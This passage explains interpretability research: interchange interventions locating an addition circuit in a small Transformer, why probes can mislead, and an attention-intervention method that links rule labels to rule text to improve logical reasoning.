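For the second bit of 1011, the retrieved bit is 0 and the carry is 1, so the output is 1. If we insert the carry from 1010, which is 0 at that place, the circuit predicts an output of 0. Lu and colleagues made such swaps inside a trained two-layer Transformer and counted how often its output matched the prediction. To find where the model stores each value, they searched for a direction in its vectors that makes the swaps succeed, then tested that direction on new pairs of inputs.

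With 16-bit numbers, the exchanges succeeded 98 percent of the time for retrieval, 96 percent for the carry and 97 percent for the output, where chance is 50 percent. They worked best in the predicted places, which were the first attention layer for retrieval, the first feed-forward block for the carry and the second feed-forward block for the output. When Lu and colleagues replaced the XOR in the prediction with AND or OR, success for the output fell to 52 percent with AND and 54 percent with OR. In an untrained model, success was at chance for all three operations, so the search for a direction can't produce the result by itself.

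Attention must still bring in the lower bits, but the AND and the XOR happen afterwards. A heat map could show which bits the model collected without showing how it combined them.

In the same study, simple probes recovered all three values with at least 97 percent accuracy, but when Lu and colleagues made the exchanges along the directions the probes had found, only 68 to 82 percent succeeded. The probes had therefore read the values accurately along directions that overlapped only partly with the ones the model used. This is a reason for caution about MechanisticProbe and other probes that no one has tested by intervention.

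The model answered all its training examples correctly after about 1,800 steps, but did not reliably solve new ones until about step 18,600. The predicted circuit appeared between steps 12,500 and 18,600. From about step 1,800 to step 12,500, the model answered the training examples correctly with no sign of the circuit, so a heat map that matched the logic of addition would have been unfaithful.

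### Directing attention to the right rule

Researchers can also intervene on attention to try to improve a model's reasoning. In *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue gave each rule a label, such as "Rule14", and had models cite the labels in their written reasoning. When a model cites a label, the rule's text may be far back in the prompt, so the method strengthens the link between the two.

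It begins with the shapes of attention patterns. In the last layer of Qwen3-8B, the study distinguishes three kinds of head on a ProofWriter problem:

- **Anchor heads** attend from each token mostly to itself, which shows up as a diagonal line in a plot of the attention matrix.
- **Copy heads** attend from a repeated phrase to its earlier occurrence, which produces short diagonals. One such head links "Gary is round" in the list of known facts to the step that derived it.
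- **Aggregation heads** attend from many later tokens to one informative token, which produces vertical lines.

The main version of the method selects anchor and copy heads by measuring how much of the strong attention lies on diagonals. This needs no answer key, unlike selecting heads by their agreement with known answers. But a diagonal shows only where a head attends, not whether the head performs the function its name suggests.

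In the selected heads, the method changes the dot products before the softmax step. When a label attends to the text of its own rule, the method adds

$$c \times \text{median}(S) + b$$

where $S$ contains the head's scaled dot products and $c$ and $b$ are constants. It can also block attention from the label to the text of other rules. If three tokens have scaled dot products of 2, 1 and 0, for example, adding 2 to the third raises its attention weight from 0.09 to 0.42. The median can be negative, in which case a positive $c$ would weaken the link unless $b$ makes up for it.

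The study reports better accuracy on ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and two other logic datasets for models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, with almost no extra computation. The ProofWriter and PrOntoQA problems came from the hardest subsets, with five-step proofs. Results for the largest Qwen3 model were competitive with those of systems that combine GPT-4 with a symbolic solver or prompt it over several rounds.

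Such gains suggest that a model can use a rule's text when its attention is directed there. Spiegel and colleagues found something similar when they raised attention to the required tokens. But these gains are evidence about the altered model, in which the intervention supplies the correct link between label and rule. The unaltered model may have solved many of the same problems with little direct attention to the rule's text, for instance by using information about the rule that earlier layers had already moved to other token positions.
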